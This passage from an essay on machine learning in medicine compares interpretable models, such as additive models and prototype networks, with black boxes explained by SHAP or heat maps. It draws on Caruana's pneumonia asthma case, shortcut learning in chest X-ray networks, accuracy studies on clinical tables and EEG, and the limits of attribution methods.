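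Some of Rudin's readers would go further than the stricter rule. Hatherley and colleagues (2023) defend choosing a less accurate interpretable model in some circumstances, and Grote would give up some peak performance for a model that behaves predictably in different hospitals. Babic and colleagues think the choice depends on the task. They would use the more accurate black box to detect abnormal heart rhythms, but an interpretable model to decide which patients get scarce dialysis machines, even if it were somewhat less accurate, because people are entitled to know the rules by which they are refused treatment.

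A ban would also require someone to decide what "equally well" means. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, the black box reached an AUC of 0.917 and a generalized additive model, which adds up one readable curve per input, reached 0.900. If a regulator considered that difference important, Rudin's rule would permit the black box, and its users would again have to rely on explanations. The paper treats that as a good result, because a predictor derived from the SHAP explanations reached 0.895, almost as high as the additive model's score. But an AUC measures how well the explanations predict the outcome across many patients. Rudin's COMPAS example shows that a stand-in model can predict well while using the wrong inputs, so a doctor cannot infer from the 0.895 whether the list of important features for a particular patient is faithful.

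## Faults found by reading models: Caruana's pneumonia case and others

In arguing for interpretable models, Rudin assumes that people who can read a model will notice its faults. The best-known medical evidence for this comes from a pneumonia project in the mid-1990s. Post-hoc explanations have also exposed faults, most famously in chest X-ray models.

### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the rest at home. The team compared several kinds of model, and neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset, a network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results.

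The team also tried a program that derives if-then rules from data. Its rules were less accurate than the network but easy to read. One of them assigned patients with a history of asthma a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls asking the project's doctors about this. They considered asthma a serious risk factor, but after some thought they said the pattern was probably real. People with asthma pay attention to their breathing and seek help early. Hospitals usually admitted them at once, often straight to intensive care, and this worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

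A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home might therefore send home the kind of patients who had survived because they were admitted.

The team assumed that the neural network had picked up the same pattern. They knew of several possible repairs, such as retraining it without the asthmatic patients or without the asthma input. They still withheld the network because they couldn't tell what else might need repairing. If pregnant women also received unusually aggressive care, for instance, the network might recommend treating them at home. The team chose logistic regression instead. It also had a weight that lowered the predicted risk for asthmatics, but anyone could find and change that weight.

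This was a reasonable precaution, but it is weak evidence about what the network had learned. Caruana and his co-workers inferred that the network contained the asthma pattern and do not report testing for it. They could have compared each patient's predicted risk with asthma switched on and off, keeping everything else in the record the same. The same test on every other input might have revealed more suspicious patterns. Faults that depend on a combination of inputs would have taken much more work to find, since the 46 inputs in one of the project's datasets form 1,035 pairs.

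### The additive model

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues went back to that dataset. It covers 14,199 pneumonia patients, of whom 1,542 died, and its inputs range from age and earlier illnesses to blood tests and X-ray findings. They used a generalized additive model and let it include, besides the curves, a few terms for pairs of inputs:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{i<j}f_{ij}(x_i,x_j).$$

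Here $p$ is the probability of death, $\beta_0$ is the baseline, and $f_j$ is the curve for input $x_j$. The left-hand side is the log-odds, a scale on which contributions can be added while the probability stays between 0 and 1. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. In the pneumonia model, the curve for age is flat up to about 50, climbs steeply from the late sixties and levels off in the late eighties.

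The software builds the curves from many small decision trees, each using a single input. It then searches for pairs of inputs that explain some of the remaining error. It kept ten of the 1,035 possible pairs, for a total of 56 terms in the model. One of the ten combines age with cancer, because cancer raised the risk most in the youngest adults. A heat map with one input along each side shows a pair's full effect, as a curve does for a single input.

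Caruana and colleagues compared the AUC of five methods on these patients and on a larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. LogitBoost, like a random forest, combines many decision trees.

| Model | Death from pneumonia | Readmission within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model, single inputs only | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
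| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The table omits the old neural network, which beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same pneumonia patients and so roughly matched the additive model. These differences are small. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) trained newer models on the pneumonia data. An additive model reached 0.853 and a random forest 0.845, and each figure varied by about 0.005 between splits of the data. On this dataset at least, the readable model was no less accurate.

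The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk. So did the terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the original project had not recognised as problems. Caruana later added heart disease to the list and, in the slides for his talk *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, an obstructed airway. He and his colleagues suspected that these conditions lowered the predicted risk for the same reason as asthma, because patients who have them reach a doctor sooner and get more intensive care. This explanation was a guess based on the asthma case, and the 2015 paper proposed changing the terms only if further investigation supported it.

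The curves also exposed oddities in the data. The heart rate curve was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute, and no patient had a recorded value in that range. The dataset listed a heart rate of 0 for 91% of patients, which meant that the rate was normal or that nobody had measured it.

### Changing the asthma term

A doctor can repair the model by deleting or redrawing the asthma term. The model adds up its terms to get the log-odds $s$ and converts them to a probability with $p=1/(1+e^{-s})$. About one patient in ten died, so the baseline log-odds are −2.2. Suppose the asthma term is −0.3. The table shows the effect on the predicted risk of death for an asthmatic patient who is otherwise average and for a sicker one whose other findings bring the log-odds to −0.5.

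| Asthma term (illustrative) | Risk, otherwise average patient | Risk, sicker patient |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3, as learned | 0.076 | 0.31 |
| 0, deleted | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| +0.3, redrawn | 0.13 | 0.45 |

Redrawing the term adds about 5 percentage points to the average patient's risk and 14 to the sicker patient's. A doctor who edits a curve therefore can't tell from the graph alone how much a patient's risk will change.

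Deleting the asthma term assumes that asthma makes no difference, which the project's doctors did not believe. A better value can't be estimated from the data, because they include too few asthmatics who went without prompt treatment, so it has to come from medical judgement. The repair will probably lower the measured accuracy, because the test patients received the same care as the training patients. Caruana notes in his slides that a model scores better on the test set for predicting the patterns this care produces. The AUC therefore won't show whether +0.3 is too little or too much.

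*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a program that lets doctors make these changes by dragging parts of a curve. A physician on the team used it to edit a model, trained on data from 26,564 patients, that predicted which children would receive treatment for sepsis. The temperature curve had a peak at 96°F (35.6°C), although there is no physiological reason why a child at that temperature should be in more danger than one at 95°F. The physician replaced the peak with a straight line. The physician also flattened a dip between 103 and 104°F, which was there perhaps because doctors were waiting to see whether medicine would bring the fever down. The program removed several small dips at still higher temperatures by finding the closest curve that never falls.

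The physician worried that a child might die because their temperature fell in one of the dips, and said that "taking out unpredictable behaviors from a model to my mind is deeply safer." That is a good reason to remove a dip that nobody can explain, but Wang and colleagues did not test whether children would do better with the edited model. The edited model also still predicted which children doctors had treated rather than which had sepsis, and editing the temperature curve could not change that.

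GAM Changer recalculates the accuracy after every edit, both overall and for chosen groups, and shows which patients the edit affects. For example, raising the predicted risk for the very old affects more women than men because women live longer. The program also keeps a history of edits, so a hospital can see who changed what and undo it. A doctor who finds a fault through a SHAP list can only report it to the developers, because changing the list does not change the model.

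### What readers of an additive model can miss

Caruana points out that an insurance company forecasting deaths and costs should keep the asthma pattern in its model, because asthmatics with pneumonia did survive more often under the care they received. The fault lay in using the model to decide who should get that care. The curve looks the same for both purposes, so a reader has to know how the hospital will use the prediction and how it treated the patients in the data.

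The asthma rule was also easy to spot because it contradicted what doctors believed. A harmful pattern that agrees with their beliefs may get no attention. For example, the pneumonia model assigns a lower risk to patients with no recorded result for blood urea nitrogen, a blood test that can indicate kidney trouble. Caruana and colleagues explain that doctors don't usually order the test for patients who appear healthy. This explanation makes sense, but the pattern depends on doctors' habits as much as the asthma pattern does. At a hospital that rarely orders the test, the model would lower the estimated risk of seriously ill patients.

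Deleting a term may not remove the whole effect, because other inputs can carry part of it. Suppose wheezing, another input in the pneumonia data, also had a negative term, −0.1, because doctors treated wheezing asthmatics intensively. With the asthma term gone, an otherwise average asthmatic who wheezes would have log-odds of −2.3 and a risk of 0.091, still below average. Removing asthma from the data before training would be worse, since the model would then shift more of its effect into the curves for wheezing and lung disease. Caruana advises keeping suspicious inputs during training, so that the effect collects where people can see it, and editing them afterwards. This helps, but some of the effect may still end up in other terms.

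How much of an effect a model assigns to each of several related inputs depends on the training algorithm. Chang and colleagues compared two versions of the same tree-based additive model on the Florida arrest data that Rudin used in her argument about COMPAS. One version goes through the inputs in turn, and the other always picks the input that reduces the error most. Their overall errors differed by about 0.5%. The first showed a clear effect of race, while the second showed almost none, probably because stronger inputs related to race had absorbed it. Someone who read only the second model could conclude that race played no part in the data.

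Chang and colleagues found similar disagreements in records of 24,508 intensive-care patients. For many of the healthier patients, nobody had measured how well the lungs pass oxygen into the blood, and whoever prepared the data filled the gaps with the average, 332. In a tree-based model, the risk drops sharply at exactly 332, which reveals the substitution. A model built from smooth curves can't represent such a drop, so its curve bends over the whole range from 300 to 600 and underestimates the risk of patients who really had those values. The two models' AUCs were 0.834 and 0.828, and a doctor who saw only the smooth curve would have had little reason to object to it.

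The tree-based curves can also mislead. They show risk dipping near systolic blood pressures of 175, 200 and 225, which Chang and colleagues attribute to doctors treating patients more aggressively above those thresholds. But when the researchers generated artificial outcomes from a smooth blood-pressure curve, the tree-based models still produced a jump at 225 and a drop at 175. A dip is therefore a reason to check treatment records, but it doesn't prove that treatment lowered the risk.

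All of these curves are perfectly faithful to their models, which compute their predictions from them, but the curves disagree about the patients. Because many equally accurate models exist, Rudin hopes that one of them is simple. Chang's comparison suggests that there may be several simple models that describe the same data differently.

A model's size can also make it hard to read in full. The readmission model used data from nearly 200,000 patients, with 3,956 inputs and 4,456 terms. At one minute per term, reading the pneumonia model would take less than an hour, while reading this one would take more than 74 hours. Caruana and colleagues looked at three patients instead of reading every term, and showed the six terms that raised each patient's risk the most. One patient, with a predicted risk of 0.93, had received several drugs that suggested aggressive chemotherapy.

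The result looks much like a SHAP list, except that every number is exact. But moving from the average readmission rate of 8.9% to this patient's predicted risk of 93% takes a rise of about 4.9 in the log-odds, and the six listed terms add up to about 1.5. The other two thirds of the rise came from terms that were not on the list. The list is also a poor way to look for a fault like the asthma rule, which lowers the risk, because it covers only one patient and shows only terms that raise the risk.

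### Heat maps that exposed shortcuts

An X-ray has too many pixels to plot a curve for each one, so researchers who study X-ray models have relied on heat maps and other post-hoc methods. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. They trained a network on images from two of them, Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The network detected pneumonia with an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two systems, but only 0.815 on images from the third, in Indiana.

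The higher figure came largely from a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the outcome in the data but has no medical bearing on it. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images were positive for pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without looking at the X-rays, gives an AUC of 0.861. Zech and colleagues confirmed the effect by changing the proportions of positive images, which required no explanation method. With pneumonia in 5% of the training images from each hospital, the AUC was 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it rose to 0.899 on the hospitals' own images and fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

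Heat maps helped to show how a network could recognise the hospital. Zech and colleagues trained another network to do only that, and it identified 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images correctly. The maps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side. Cropping out the token would have left most of the shortcut in place, because when the researchers divided the images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty.

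They found another shortcut by looking at the images directly. Mount Sinai's wards and emergency department used machines from different manufacturers, and the system stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. A network could tell the two departments apart without error, and because pneumonia was more common on the wards, it could use the department to help predict pneumonia.

Zech's blog post *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?* includes an X-ray marked "portable", the word in Rudin's example. Technicians take portable machines to patients who are too ill to go to the radiology department, so the word is a sign of serious illness. The heat map gave the word a positive weight and the area of lung that looked like pneumonia a large negative weight. The model still ranked the patient above most others for risk, mainly because of the edges of the image.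 The map could show the mistake about the lung because it kept negative values, which Grad-CAM discards.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, many groups published networks that detected the disease in chest X-rays with apparently high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way. Their positive images came from scientific papers and websites and their negative images came from the NIH, so any difference between the sources also separated sick patients from healthy ones. The networks lost half their predictive performance on images from elsewhere.

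Saliency maps suggested why. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the left and right markers, arrows drawn on the images, and the edges of the picture. DeGrave and colleagues then tested the markers' effect by swapping them between an image with COVID-19 and one without. The predicted log-odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 for the positive image and rose by 13.85 for the negative one, multiplying the negative image's odds by about a million. For comparison, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's score as much, and only four raised the negative image's score more.

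This is better evidence than a heat map alone because the changed output comes from the network itself, and it is the best case so far for post-hoc explanations. The drop in accuracy showed that something was wrong, the researchers used the maps to decide what to test, and the swaps confirmed their suspicion. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that hospitals should not use such models without explanations, and add that tests at other hospitals can miss a shortcut that also works there. For example, networks can recognise a patient's sex at any hospital, so if more men than women have COVID-19 everywhere, a network could gain accuracy from sex without detecting any sign of the disease.

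Heat maps are less suited to shortcuts that have no location. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that positive and negative images in COVIDx, a widely used COVID-19 collection, differed in sharpness and contrast, which are properties of the whole picture. The study's networks, each trained to detect one kind of shortcut, detected these differences in COVIDx but not in three collections that medical professionals had assembled.

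Treatment can also create a shortcut in an image, much as it created the asthma rule. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, and Zech and colleagues warn that a network may learn to recognise the tube. Such a network could do well at every hospital that tested it on existing images. In an emergency department, it could miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis. A heat map that highlighted the tube would reveal the problem to a radiologist, who knows that the tube is inserted after the diagnosis.

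### How often do people miss a fault?

These reports describe only faults that somebody found, so they don't show how many were missed. If researchers found five faults in a group of models, their reports would look the same whether the models had six faults or fifty. A team that sees nothing unusual in its heat maps also has less to publish, whether the model is sound or the maps failed to reveal a fault.

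People miss faults even in models they can read. In the 1990s the pneumonia project chose a logistic regression, which gave each input a visible weight, but the questions about chest pain and lung disease came up only with the additive model some twenty years later. Either the old weights for these inputs did not look suspicious or nobody followed them up.

The reports also don't include the number of false alarms. For example, if patients with chest pain had a lower risk for some reason unrelated to their treatment, a doctor who changed the model's chest pain term to remove that effect would make the model worse.

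The cases also can't show whether interpretable models or post-hoc explanations reveal more faults, because none of these teams tried both on the same fault. To measure how often readers miss faults, researchers have to put them into models deliberately, so that they know how many there are.

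## Do interpretable models predict as well?

An interpretable model is of little use to patients if it misses more sick people than a black box would. Caruana's additive model predicted pneumonia deaths about as well as a random forest, but that was on one dataset. Rudin's claim that hospitals can usually do without black boxes needs broader evidence, and the evidence differs for tables of patient data, for images and recordings, and for open-ended diagnosis.

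### Tables of patient data

For years the main reference on this question was a review of 71 studies. Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning*, extracted 282 comparisons between logistic regression and machine learning from them. They measured each difference on the scale

$$\mathrm{logit}(\mathrm{AUC})=\log\frac{\mathrm{AUC}}{1-\mathrm{AUC}},$$

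which stretches the range near 1, where improvements are harder to achieve. In the 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias, the average difference was 0.00, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.18. In the other 137, where weak methods may have favoured one side, machine learning was ahead by 0.34. If logistic regression has an AUC of 0.80, a lead of 0.34 means an AUC of about 0.85 for machine learning. Most of the apparent advantage therefore came from the less reliable comparisons. But the interval for the better ones still runs from about 0.77 to 0.83 on the same reckoning, so the review could not exclude a small advantage for either side.

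Machine learning also includes models that are not black boxes. *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the review's definition, under which even a logistic regression can count as machine learning if software chooses its inputs and settings.

Hu and colleagues think that clinical tables tend to suit logistic regression because they usually have few patients, few inputs, which doctors chose for good reasons, a yes-or-no outcome, and a lot of noise from errors and missing values. Complex models need more data. By one estimate they cite, a random forest may need more than 20 times as many events (deaths, say) per input as logistic regression. If logistic regression needed 10 deaths per input, the forest would need over 200. Caruana's pneumonia data had about 34 deaths per input, which may help explain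 why the forest gained so little there.

Newer medical comparisons mostly agree with the 2019 review. *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy* covers models that predict which stroke patients will fare badly even if doctors reopen the blocked artery. The regression models had a mean AUC of 0.83 (range 0.78 to 0.87), and the machine learning models had a mean of 0.81 (range 0.65 to 0.98). The machine learning range was wider probably because many of the models were trained on few patients. These averages are a rough guide because they come from different groups of patients, and two of the studies found machine learning slightly better. In *Machine learning models for predicting metabolic syndrome to support clinical decision-making*, a study of adults with HIV, logistic regression had the highest AUC, though a random forest came close.

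Additive models can follow curves that logistic regression misses. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, tested several of them on health data from 70,692 people, with diabetes as the outcome. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.825. The explainable boosting machine, a current version of Caruana's additive model, reached 0.829 with a separate curve for each input and 0.831 when it also included pairs of inputs. The gain was far larger on a bicycle-rental dataset whose inputs interact strongly. There, the typical error fell from 142 with a linear model to 100 with single-input curves and 49 with pairs added. A hospital that tries only logistic regression may therefore underestimate what an interpretable model can do.

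Koike argues that the curves and heat maps of these additive models are often too irregular to check against medical knowledge. The alternative, BAM, allows only smooth hills and valleys over two inputs at a time. With 15 of them, it scored 0.824 on the diabetes data, no better than logistic regression. The simpler shapes reduced accuracy by about 0.007 in this case.

The newest competitors to interpretable models are tabular foundation models, which are trained on a large number of tables before being applied to a hospital's own. *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (Lotfian Delouee, In 't Veld and Schut, 2026) lists 45 of them. The best known, TabPFN, is a black box that takes a table of past patients along with the new patient's record and returns a prediction without further training. Its developers' report, *TabPFN-3* (2026), counts 98 published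 uses in health care and the life sciences.

A hospital can't assume that the latest black-box model will predict better than an older one on its own patients. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), TabPFN, the newer model, averaged 0.854 over 49 datasets, while XGBoost, a widely used program for combining decision trees, averaged 0.828. But *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) reports that XGBoost did better than TabPFN-3 on two large intensive-care databases, scoring 0.819 to 0.792 on MIMIC and 0.792 to 0.759 on eICU.

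*RAD-TFM* (2026) includes logistic regression in its comparison. The table shows AUCs for two versions of a heart-scan dataset and for three tasks that use gene activity to identify where a tumour originated. CatBoost is another program that combines decision trees, and the omentum is a fold of fatty tissue in the abdomen.

| Task | Logistic regression | CatBoost | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart scan, first version | 0.780 | 0.844 | 0.852 |
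| Heart scan, second version | 0.928 | 0.950 | 0.935 |
| Colon or uterus | 0.967 | 0.970 | 0.962 |
| Omentum or ovary | 0.862 | 0.975 | 0.956 |
| Omentum or any other tissue | 0.711 | 0.982 | 0.986 |

Logistic regression predicts nearly as well on two of the five tasks but very poorly on the last. Gene data have thousands of inputs per patient, far more than the short clinical tables that Hu and colleagues describe. The comparison doesn't include an additive model, so it doesn't show how much of the gap a better interpretable model would close.

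A black box can also look better because it has better inputs. The Sepsis ImmunoScore had a higher AUC than the older SOFA score, but measuring what its random forest contributes would require fitting an additive model or a new points score to the same inputs.

Direct comparisons between additive models and tree ensembles have found small gaps in performance. Caruana's additive model performed about as well as the ensembles, and in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* the additive model scored 0.017 lower. For an ordinary clinical table with a few dozen inputs, a hospital should therefore expect to lose little or no predictive performance by choosing an interpretable model. With thousands of inputs, it should run the comparison before assuming anything about the size of the gap.

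### Why simple models keep up

Rudin's explanation is the Rashomon set, the collection of models that are almost as accurate as the best one. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019), which she wrote with Lesia Semenova and Ronald Parr, develops it with the Rashomon ratio,

$$r=\frac{\text{size of the Rashomon set}}{\text{size of the set of all models considered}}.$$

If $r$ is large, good models are common, and some of them are likely to be simple. Suppose that 500 of the models under consideration are simple enough to read, and that they are scattered among the rest as if someone had drawn them at random. The chance that at least one of them is in the Rashomon set is then about

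$$1-(1-r)^{500}.$$

If one model in 100 is in the set, this chance is over 99%, but if only one in 10,000 is, it falls to about 5%. Real simple models are not drawn at random, though. No points score can represent an effect that appears only when three findings occur together, so trying more of them doesn't help. The paper's proof that the set contains simpler models relies on assumptions like random drawing.

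Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, explain why noise would make the ratio large for medical data. Two patients may have identical records, yet one dies and the other recovers. No model can predict both outcomes from the record, and a complex model fitted closely to such data will learn accidents of the training data. It then does worse when an analyst tests it on other patients, so the analyst switches to a simpler type of model. Among those simpler models, a larger share perform about as well as the best of them.

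This fits what Hu and colleagues write about noisy clinical tables, and it explains why the gap might be wider for gene activity or images, where the inputs can determine the answer almost completely. But a ratio counted among simple models only compares them with the best simple model. A hospital still has to test on its own data whether the best simple model matches the best black box.

Developers can use a black box to help find a simple model. *Translation of Black-Box Clinical Prediction Models into Standalone Transparent Nomograms* (2026) does this for heart transplantation. Its nomogram, a printed set of scales from which a doctor reads off points and adds them up, is meant to replace the black box rather than explain it.

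### What a difference of 0.01 means for patients

The Rashomon set contains the models that predict about equally well, so it depends on how much worse a model can predict and still be included. An AUC that is higher by 0.01 means that the model correctly ranks one more pair in every hundred, where each pair is a patient with the outcome and a patient without it. But hospitals set a threshold and respond to the alarms, so the effect on patients depends on where along the ROC curve the better model improves.

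This invented example has 10,000 emergency patients, 200 of whom have sepsis. Each model uses a threshold at which it falsely flags 5% of the patients without sepsis. In each row, the better model's AUC is higher by exactly 0.01.

| Where the better model catches more of the sick patients | Extra sepsis cases caught at this threshold |
|---|---|
| 10 percentage points more, at false-alarm rates up to 10% | 20 |
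| 1 point more, at every false-alarm rate | 2 |
| 2 points more, at false-alarm rates above 50% | 0 |

Catching twenty more patients with sepsis would be a strong reason to accept a black box. The last model would offer no benefit, because no emergency department would use a threshold that flags over half of its healthy patients. Someone who knows only the two AUCs can't tell these cases apart.

The better model may also raise more false alarms. Hu and colleagues recommend decision curve analysis, which weighs the two against each other. For $n$ patients, with $TP$ true alarms and $FP$ false ones, the net benefit is

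$$\frac{TP}{n}-\frac{FP}{n}\cdot\frac{p_t}{1-p_t},$$

where $p_t$ is the risk at which a doctor would just decide to act. If doctors act at a risk of 5%, they accept 19 false alarms for one true one. A black box that caught five more patients at the price of 95 more false alarms would then be no better than the interpretable model. Only one of the 71 studies in the 2019 review reported a measure of this kind, and 56 did not address whether the predicted risks matched the actual ones.

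A difference of 0.01 in AUC may also be due to chance. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* reports AUCs of 0.842 for TabPFN-3 and 0.828 for XGBoost on a small diabetes dataset, each with a spread of more than 0.02. A model's AUC can fall by far more when it moves to another hospital, as it did for the pneumonia network of Zech and colleagues. A hospital choosing between two models that differ by 0.01 in their developers' data would learn more from testing both on its own patients.

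### Images and recordings

Points scores and additive models need inputs that a doctor can interpret, which rules out single pixels and single instants of a brain recording. For such data, the main interpretable alternative is a prototype model, which scores a new case by its similarity to stored examples, as Rudin's networks for birds and breast X-rays do.

*Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum* (Barnett, Guo and colleagues, 2022) presents an interpretable neural network for electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Intensive-care units use EEG to find seizures and similar patterns that can injure the brain. The network sorts each recording into one of six classes: seizures, four kinds of periodic or rhythmic activity, and everything else.

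It first turns the recording $x$ into a list of 1,275 numbers, $f(x)$. It then measures the angle between this list and the list $p_j$ for each stored example, and converts the angle into a similarity. The score for class $c$ is

$$s_c=\sum_j w_{cj}\,\mathrm{sim}\big(f(x),p_j\big),$$

where $w_{cj}$ is the weight that example $j$ carries for class $c$. A final step turns the six scores into probabilities. Each stored example is a real recording that at least 20 experts had labelled. Some examples belong to two classes, because many recordings fall between a seizure and one of the milder patterns. A user sees the three closest examples and how much each contributed.

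Barnett and colleagues used 50,697 recordings from 2,711 patients at Massachusetts General Hospital, about half of them for training. Their prototype model had an AUC of 0.87 for seizures, between 0.92 and 0.96 for the four periodic and rhythmic patterns, and 0.80 for the remaining class. It outperformed SPaRCNet, the leading black-box model for the task, by a statistically significant margin.

The result supports Rudin's position, but the prototype network started from the trained weights of SPaRCNet, the black box, so much of the learning had already happened. The experiment shows that developers can convert a black box into a prototype model without losing accuracy, but not that a prototype model trained from scratch would be as accurate. The conversion also doesn't make the 1,275 numbers easier to interpret, so a doctor still can't see why the network treated two recordings as similar.

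On 1,500 recordings from another Boston hospital, the average AUC fell from 0.91 to 0.85. The mix of patterns there was very different, with 60% in the "everything else" class compared with 22% in the original data. In a small trial, eight medical workers who were not EEG experts classified 100 recordings with and without the model, and their accuracy was 71% with it and 47% without it. They saw its predicted probabilities next to a similar example, so the improvement can't be credited to the examples alone. The trial used recordings on which experts largely agreed.

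Doctors can use a prototype model for EEG without giving up accuracy. The case that this also holds for X-rays and other images is weaker, given Grote's doubts about the evidence for Rudin's breast model. A developer who wants to use a black box for images should at least try the conversion that worked for EEG.

### Open-ended diagnosis

All of these models predict an outcome chosen in advance, such as whether a patient has sepsis. A doctor facing a puzzling illness has to decide what to ask, which tests to order and when to stop, and the diagnosis may be any disease. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) announced results for MAI-DxO, a system that works this way, along with a paper in *Science*. MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians who could consult reference works.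 On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes the test and an earlier version of the system. Its co-authors include Lundberg, who co-developed SHAP, and Ribeiro, who co-developed LIME. The system or physician starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions and orders tests. A language model with the full case file returns only what each question or test would have revealed, and makes up a consistent result if the file doesn't contain one. Another language model grades the final diagnosis using rules written by physicians.

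MAI-DxO has one language model play five doctors. One keeps a list of the three most likely diseases with their probabilities, another picks tests that would distinguish between them, and a third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. The other two watch the costs and check for mistakes. Most of the accuracy comes from the language model itself. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 model got 78.6% of the cases right on its own and at most 85.5% with the five roles.

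EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the physicians worked alone, although hospitals would normally refer such hard cases to specialists, and that simulated cases can't establish whether patients would do better. Microsoft plans a study with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Even so, a lead of 47 percentage points on the hard cases is much larger than the differences of 0.01 between models for tabular clinical data.

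No interpretable model does this task. An additive model needs a fixed list of inputs and one defined outcome, and a prototype model needs stored examples of every possible answer, including diseases that most doctors never see. The closest older tool is specialist software that suggests diagnoses from a list of findings, and some of it uses disease descriptions that people can read. M3 Global Research reports that OpenAI's o1-preview, a language model, did better than both a specialist diagnostic program and clinicians in a study by Harvard researchers. Language models can also help to write interpretable models. In *Medical Heuristic Learning* (2026), one produces readable clinical decision rules, but rules for a defined prediction can't be used to work through an unfamiliar case.

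MAI-DxO is not interpretable, even though the discussion among its five simulated doctors is readable, because the same black box writes every line and the written argument may not be what determined the diagnosis. A real doctor can still check the argument against the test results and order a biopsy to confirm the answer. Rudin's proposed ban would not apply to open-ended diagnosis, because it covers only tasks where an interpretable model performs equally well, and none does here. The choice is between doctors using a black box whose answers they can check and doctors working without it.

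## What mathematics says an attribution can show

When a black-box model predicts better than any interpretable model, its users may have only a SHAP list or a heat map as an explanation of why it rated a patient as high-risk. Some limits of these explanations follow from their definitions, so faster computers and better software cannot remove them.

### Compared with which patients?

In the invented sepsis example, the reference patients were young and had normal lactate, and SHAP assigned 0.25 to the old patient's high lactate and 0.15 to age. Suppose the reference patients are old instead, still with normal lactate. The starting value is then 0.10, the model's predicted risk for such patients. Age gets 0 because replacing the patient's age with a reference patient's no longer changes the prediction. Lactate gets the whole difference between the patient's predicted risk and the starting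 value, 0.45 − 0.10 = 0.35.

Both lists are computed correctly. One explains why the patient's risk is higher than a healthy young person's, and the other explains why it is higher than that of other old people. With equal numbers of young and old reference patients, the shares would be 0.30 and 0.075. Hwang and colleagues make the general point that the background data are part of what SHAP estimates, so each choice of background defines its own correct values. Drawing more samples brings the estimates closer to the correct values for one background, but someone still has to decide which comparison the doctors need.

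In a linear model, a feature's share is its coefficient times the difference between the patient's value and the reference average, so changing the reference patients can change the share's sign. Suppose a model adds 0.2 to the log-odds of sepsis for every mmol/L of lactate, and the patient's lactate is 3. If the reference patients come from an emergency department where the average is 1.5, lactate gets +0.3. If they come from an intensive-care unit where the average is 4, it gets −0.2. A nurse would see the same lactate as a warning in the first case and as reassurance in the second, although higher lactate raises the predicted risk in both. With a label such as "compared with other emergency patients", the nurse would at least know what the number means.

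### Inputs that rise and fall together

Many clinical measurements are correlated. People with a large waist, for example, usually have a high body mass index (BMI). When SHAP works out what the model would predict from a group of known inputs $S$, it can fill in the others in two ways:

$$v_{\text{break}}(S)=\mathbb E\big[f(x_S,X_{\text{rest}})\big],\qquad v_{\text{keep}}(S)=\mathbb E\big[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\big].$$

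Software that breaks the correlation between features takes the missing values from any reference patient, so it may combine a very large waist with a very thin person's BMI. To keep the correlation, it has to average only over patients who share the known values. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020), co-authored by Lundberg, explains that the original SHAP paper defined its values by keeping the correlation but in practice approximated them by breaking it.

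Researchers compared two attribution methods, one that keeps the correlations between features and one that breaks them, on a linear model that predicted death within five years for 25,535 people in an American health survey. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not BMI. BMI received credit only under the method that kept the correlations.

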